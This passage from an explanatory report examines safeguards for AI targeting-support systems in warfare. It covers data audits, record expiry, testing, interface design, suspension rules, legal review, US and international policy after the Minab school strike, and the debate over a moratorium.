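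A fixed threshold would also do little to limit the number of strikes. If the threshold were five expected civilian deaths per strike, an army could carry out 100 strikes a year with four expected deaths each, or 400 in total. If it carried out 18,250 such strikes, the total would be 73,000, and every strike would still be below the threshold. The estimates of civilian deaths might also come from the same flawed data as the targets, like the phone count that left out people with flat batteries.

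Limiting these strikes to high-value targets would reduce their number more directly, provided the definition of "high-value" stayed narrow. But an army that ran short of targets could widen the definition, much as Israeli officers say their army lowered Lavender's threshold.

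## Safeguards from data collection to the final decision

Allowing strikes only on high-value targets would reduce the number of strikes, but it would not make a target list more accurate. Other safeguards aim to stop a wrong label, record or recommendation before anyone acts on it. Few of these have been tested in a published trial in real targeting, so the evidence comes mostly from other fields and past failures.

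### Training data and target records

A record of origin shows who collected or labelled a piece of data, when, and on what evidence. It is most useful after someone finds an error. Suppose one team labelled 500 of the 10,000 people in a training set, and an investigator discovers that the team mistook rescue workers for fighters. If each label has a record of which team made it, developers can recheck only those 500 people. Otherwise they have to recheck all 10,000, which at an hour per person takes 10,000 hours instead of 500.

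Records of where data came from can reveal that three reports were all copied from the same database entry. Kapusta and colleagues propose that developers show the origin of their training data as part of the evidence for fielding a system. This takes a lot of clerical work, contractors or allied intelligence services may refuse to name their sources, and a well-documented label can still be wrong.

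In a label audit, auditors check for such errors directly by comparing a sample of labels with evidence that the labellers did not use. In the earlier example, 150 of the 1,000 people labelled "fighter" were rescue workers, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 15 of them. Smaller groups are easier to miss. If only ten of the 1,000 were wrongly labelled, all from one ambulance crew, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time. Auditors should therefore also sample separately from groups of people who behave alike.

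A one-time audit of labels won't catch records that later go out of date. A target database therefore needs both data cleaning, which removes errors, and data hygiene, which keeps data accurate and relevant for as long as anyone uses it. CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by two UN disarmament researchers, draws this distinction.

An expiry date can enforce this upkeep. Each entry records when an analyst last checked it against new evidence, and after a set period the software blocks strikes on the site until someone checks it again. If 1 per cent of 1,000 military sites pass to civilians each year and analysts correctly recheck every site once a year, about five entries will be wrong on an average day. Without any checks, about 96 would be wrong after ten years. At half an hour per site, the checks would take 500 hours a year.

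A block is stricter than a warning, which users can ignore. According to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed the targeting platform's alerts about old intelligence before the strikes on Iran. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a civilian example, a fatal crash in 2016 in which the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more alerts, along with a rule that eventually suspends the feature for drivers who keep ignoring them. It is unclear how well these changes worked, and the American regulator opened a new investigation four months later, so the case does not show that blocks succeed.

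A block can also fail if analysts renew entries without checking them. Reviewers reportedly considered the building in Minab several times and left the entry unchanged. The software could require a recent image and the analyst's name for each renewal. Troops under attack may need a way around the block, but an officer who overrides it should have to give a written reason, so auditors can see how often this happens.

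### Tests

To measure how often a system is right, testers need ground truth, meaning answers established by reliable means. If the answers come from the people who labelled the training data, the test will contain the same mistakes. Testers can get reliable answers by parking their own vehicles on a training ground or by using buildings that inspectors have entered. Establishing whether someone in enemy territory belongs to an armed group is much harder, so systems that rate people are the hardest to test.

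A good test result may also leave a significant error rate undetected. Suppose a system is tested on 300 civilian buildings and wrongly marks none of them. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 false positives in a city with 100,000 civilian buildings. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the system would have to make no errors on about 3,000 civilian buildings.

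Tests in field conditions are meant to catch distribution shift, like Maven's failures in snow. Kapusta and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a defined scope. If the scope is desert footage taken in daylight, a commander who wants to use it in snow would have to test it there first or treat its output only as a hint. Kapusta and colleagues concede that testers often cannot collect enough data to cover every foreseeable situation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

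Kapusta and colleagues also warn against dividing the tests among teams that do not communicate. In their example, security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses and a safety board examines a robot's mechanics, but nobody checks whether manipulated images could make the robot move dangerously. The same could happen with a target list if one team tests the classifier, another tests the map software, and neither checks how old the records are.

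Developers need to test again after every change. CIGI describes regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that an update has not made anything worse. Developers have to break down the results by type of case.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 950 familiar sites | 55 | 20 |
| Errors on 50 flour depots | 5 | 20 |
| All errors | 60 | 40 |

Judged by the total, the update is an improvement, but it makes four times as many mistakes about flour depots.

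Retesting takes time, which matters because quick retraining began to restore Maven's performance in Ukraine. Developers can run a regression test on stored images within hours, so it need not delay an urgent update much. A new field test takes longer, so Kapusta and colleagues want retests to follow a schedule or particular events, including changes in the conditions of use when the software has not changed.

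### What the operator sees

An interface can require analysts to record their own judgement before it shows them the system's, so they have to examine the evidence without knowing the system's answer. This does not always prevent deference. In the simulated drone mission, participants answered first and still reversed most of their answers when a robot disagreed at random, although they could not look at the picture again.

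Recording analysts' first judgements would also let an army check whether they defer too much to the AI. In the experiment with pathologists, researchers could tell that following the AI spoiled more estimates than it improved only because they had the experts' first estimates. If a first judgement takes five minutes, recording one for every name on a list of 27,800 would take about 2,300 hours. Recording them for a random tenth of the names would take about 230 hours and would still be enough to show this.

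Displays can also show the system's confidence, with the mixed results described earlier. It would be more useful to show how the system did in tests on similar cases, for example "right about 10 of 50 flour depots", and to mark any kind of case that nobody has tested. For civilian harm, the display could give a range, for example that between 20 and 80 per cent of residents might still be in a district. The commander would then see how uncertain the estimate is, whereas a green light suggests that much more is known. Explanations, which made Israeli personnel less averse to software's advice, are a less certain remedy.

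Showing each record's source and date helps users notice when a record that looks current is old. The label "ammunition depot, last checked six years ago" is more likely than "ammunition depot" alone to make users ask whether the site is still a depot. The display should also distinguish "checked, no contradiction found" from "not checked", because users may take a missing warning as a sign that the record is accurate.

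All this makes the screen more crowded, and an officer with 50 targets to review may stop reading it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that no single design is best, but that designers should apply their chosen design consistently and tell existing users when an upgrade departs from it. This advice comes from aviation case studies and needs testing on target lists.

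### Second sources, audits and suspension

A second source is valuable only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Even partial copying makes it much more likely that both sources are wrong. If two sources each misidentify 10 per cent of civilian sites, and the second copies the first in half of all cases, both will be wrong about 5.5 per cent of the sites, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

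Requiring a second source also means missing real targets, 3,600 of the 18,000 fighters in the earlier example. Commanders will notice this loss immediately, but they will not see the civilians who were spared.

Sampled audits address careless approval and gradual decline. Each week, a separate team with plenty of time could examine 100 randomly chosen recommendations that analysts have accepted, before the strikes. This would take 50 hours at half an hour each. The team should also sample rejected and unmarked sites to learn about missed targets. The Israeli officers' account of Lavender describes only one such check, and an army that lowers its threshold after a check needs a new one.

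An audit achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. The army could decide in advance to suspend the system if the team finds more than ten errors among the 100. A system whose true error rate was 5 per cent would fail this test about once in 90 weeks. If the rate rose to 18 per cent, the audit would catch it in the first week about 98 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the auditors can tell who is a civilian, which may take more than half an hour for some of the people they check.

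A fixed rule also makes it harder to explain problems away. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita mention the British Post Office, whose trust in a faulty accounting system helped bring about the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Its managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves than that the software was wrong. Similarly, an army might see a sudden rise in the number of suspected fighters as a discovery when it should ask whether the model has changed.

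Grave civilian harm could also trigger a suspension. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, complains that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after such harm. A pause would give investigators time to look for other cases of the same error. But if any serious incident automatically shut down the whole system, an opponent would have a reason to stage one. Suspending only the part involved, such as strikes based on old records, would reduce that incentive.

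A force also needs people who can do the work while the software is off. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017 because the profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. A force without enough trained analysts will hesitate to suspend its software even when its own rule requires it to.

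### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review comes before use, so it could keep a military from planning a campaign around a very unreliable system. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review, but it is less clear whether software that only advises needs one.

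According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that decision-support software often counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare. The ICRC considers the software part of a means when it is built into a weapon platform, and a method when it influences how a force uses its weapons. Blanchard and Bruun add that states and experts have not yet examined the issue systematically.

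The objection to reviewing decision support systems is that their advice does not itself injure anyone. A commander still makes the decision, and Article 57 already governs it. If influencing the use of weapons were enough to require a review, states would also have to review maps and weather forecasts.

The ICRC has the better argument about software that proposes targets. A weather forecast may affect the timing of an attack, but rating a whole population and attacking the people with the highest ratings is a way of fighting, regardless of who gives the final approval. Reviews could be limited to software whose output helps determine whom or what a force attacks. The need for a review should then depend on how the software is used, so a map display would need one once an update allowed it to nominate targets.

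The lawyers conducting such a review need reliable error rates, and Human Rights Watch points out that they lack these when militaries field systems before proper testing. A review of the classifier also would not reveal that a database entry had gone out of date, and its conclusions may no longer hold after the developers retrain the model. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they are. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

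### American policy in December 2026

The main American rules on autonomy are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. These weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The directive can apply to target recognition in an armed drone. It does not clearly cover a separate platform like Maven, which gives people a list of targets and leaves the attack to other systems, even though a wrong entry on that list can lead to just as many deaths.

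On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The American privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), criticizes NSPM-11 for paying only "lip service" to rights and privacy laws.

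CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* notes that, besides speeding up adoption, the memorandum keeps oversight linked to reliability and accountability, and orders agencies to update their rules on testing and risk management. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum's principles will probably become requirements in government contracts. Those contracts could require suppliers to provide error rates and records of where their data came from, but if they mainly reward quick delivery, the critics will have been right.

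NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. It pointed out that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine defines them that way. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has since issued the update.

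Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, raised the gap over decision support in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and which civilian-harm staff were responsible for the risks of decision-support systems. The second question is awkward for the Pentagon because the administration ended the department's civilian-harm programme in 2025, as Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The programme had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed.

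A U.S. Senate panel has approved a bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind the system's choice of targets, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The records would help most in tracing data errors, provided the final law also covered software that only makes recommendations.

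The Pentagon has made Maven harder to remove. Harper reports that in March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it long-term funding. The work of the Pentagon's AI office has also become harder for outsiders to follow. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that Trump had the office renamed the Super Intelligence Office and that, after its website was redesigned, experts urged it to publish the kind of information its predecessor had published.

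### International texts

Existing treaty obligations, including the duty to verify targets, apply to attacks planned with AI. Newer international texts on military AI are mostly political commitments that no court can enforce.

The most detailed of these is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it should test each system for well-defined uses, train its users to resist automation bias, be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways, and make sure their own defence personnel can audit its data sources and design. Most of the safeguards in this section would help a state keep these promises. But the declaration sets no error rates or deadlines, and a state can endorse it without showing anyone its test results.

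The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. According to CIGI, more than 50 states endorsed a call to action after the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. The 2024 summit produced a "Blueprint for Action". Human Rights Watch objects that the language of "responsibility" in such documents is too abstract and may even obscure obligations that states already have. That criticism is fair if a government cites its endorsement instead of answering questions about a particular strike. But critics can still hold a government to its promise to test systems, even if the promise is vague.

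A United Nations group of government experts in Geneva deals with autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun found in 2025 that no international forum was dedicated to decision-support systems. They set out three options. States could add these systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process, or cover them only as part of military AI in general. The first option would use a decade of expertise but might neglect data problems, because participants in those talks mostly avoid singling out particular technologies. A separate process could deal with data in detail, but it would need time and money and might produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons.

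States should avoid rules that depend on whether a system is labelled decision support or an autonomous weapon. If strict rules applied only to autonomous weapons, a government could escape them by adding an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support used in this way becomes an autonomous weapon in practice.

States and other participants held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for that meeting.

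### Central Command's changes after Minab

US Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike on the school, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for reviewing targets before a strike.

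Earlier practice relied more on people to notice problems. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers normally looked over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to check satellite images for changes. Using the software only after someone notices an anomaly wastes its main advantage, which is that it can compare images of every site on the list and show people where to look.

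Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are out of date, and an automatic check flags 80 of these along with 90 correct ones. Analysts who examine the 170 flagged records will find 80 errors, compared with about 17 if they examined 170 records chosen at random. This is a good argument for using AI to check records, even for people who don't trust it to propose targets.

The check would still miss 20 outdated entries among the 830 it did not flag. If planners treat those 830 as verified, they may check them less carefully than before, repeating the mistake that some Maven users reportedly made in February. Public information can mislead too, since an armed group could have its barracks listed online as a school. Planners should therefore look more closely at flagged entries and still give unflagged ones the ordinary review.

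Maven cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If it flags an outdated entry and an analyst removes that target from one strike plan, the entry may mislead the next planner until the agency responsible changes it. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that old intelligence could cause deadly errors. Central Command has not published how many bad records the new checks catch.

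Palantir now promotes its concern for civilian protection, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this message to the company's position in a divided Washington. The new functions may still be useful, but the commercial motive is a reason to want independent test results.

### A moratorium or continued use

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch joined the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states meet several conditions. States would have to keep unreliable data, and data gathered in violation of human rights, out of systems that contribute to the use of force. Operators would need to be able to keep up with the systems' speed and scale, and decisions about life and death could not become automatic in practice. The systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

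Human Rights Watch argues that armies are testing these systems on real people, and that withdrawing a bad system afterwards is not an adequate safeguard because it may already have led to deaths. It also rejects lack of time as an excuse when an army's own choice to use AI has shortened the time for checks. It cites Project ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tried in Estonia in 2025 and said could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

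Supporters of continued use stress military need. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says AI helps leaders make better decisions faster. CSIS calculates that the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before Maven. A state that gave up this speed would be at a disadvantage against an opponent that did not, perhaps while defending its own civilians. Supporters can also argue that a moratorium would not have corrected the entry for the school in Minab.

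Figures like these support the claim that decisions are faster, but not that they are better. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven was introduced. The Intercept published the investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The rise does not prove that Maven caused the deaths, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time. But it does put the burden of proof on those who say the software protects civilians.

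The moratorium's scope depends on what "the basis for" means. If the phrase covers any contribution to a targeting decision, the moratorium would also stop software that searches the target list for schools. If it covers only decisions that rest mainly on the output, armies could keep using AI for such checks and to show analysts where to look. The second reading is better, because the first would remove some of the few tools that can find outdated records quickly. The moratorium's effect also depends on how strict the explainability condition is. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers, so a strict condition would turn the moratorium into a permanent ban.

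The case for a pause is strongest for systems that rate people. Their errors are hard to detect, there is little verified data to check them against, and when few of the people rated are combatants, most of those flagged can be civilians. The case is weaker for software that recognises tanks, because armies can test it on real vehicles and an analyst can compare its output with a picture. A pause limited to systems that rate people would also restrict armies less, so more of them might accept it.

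Any moratorium would be difficult to verify. A building hit by a missile looks the same whether software or an analyst proposed the target. A former Israeli official said that even commanders could not tell from their reports whether a finding came from an algorithm. Inspectors would need access to the records behind individual strikes, which governments usually keep secret.
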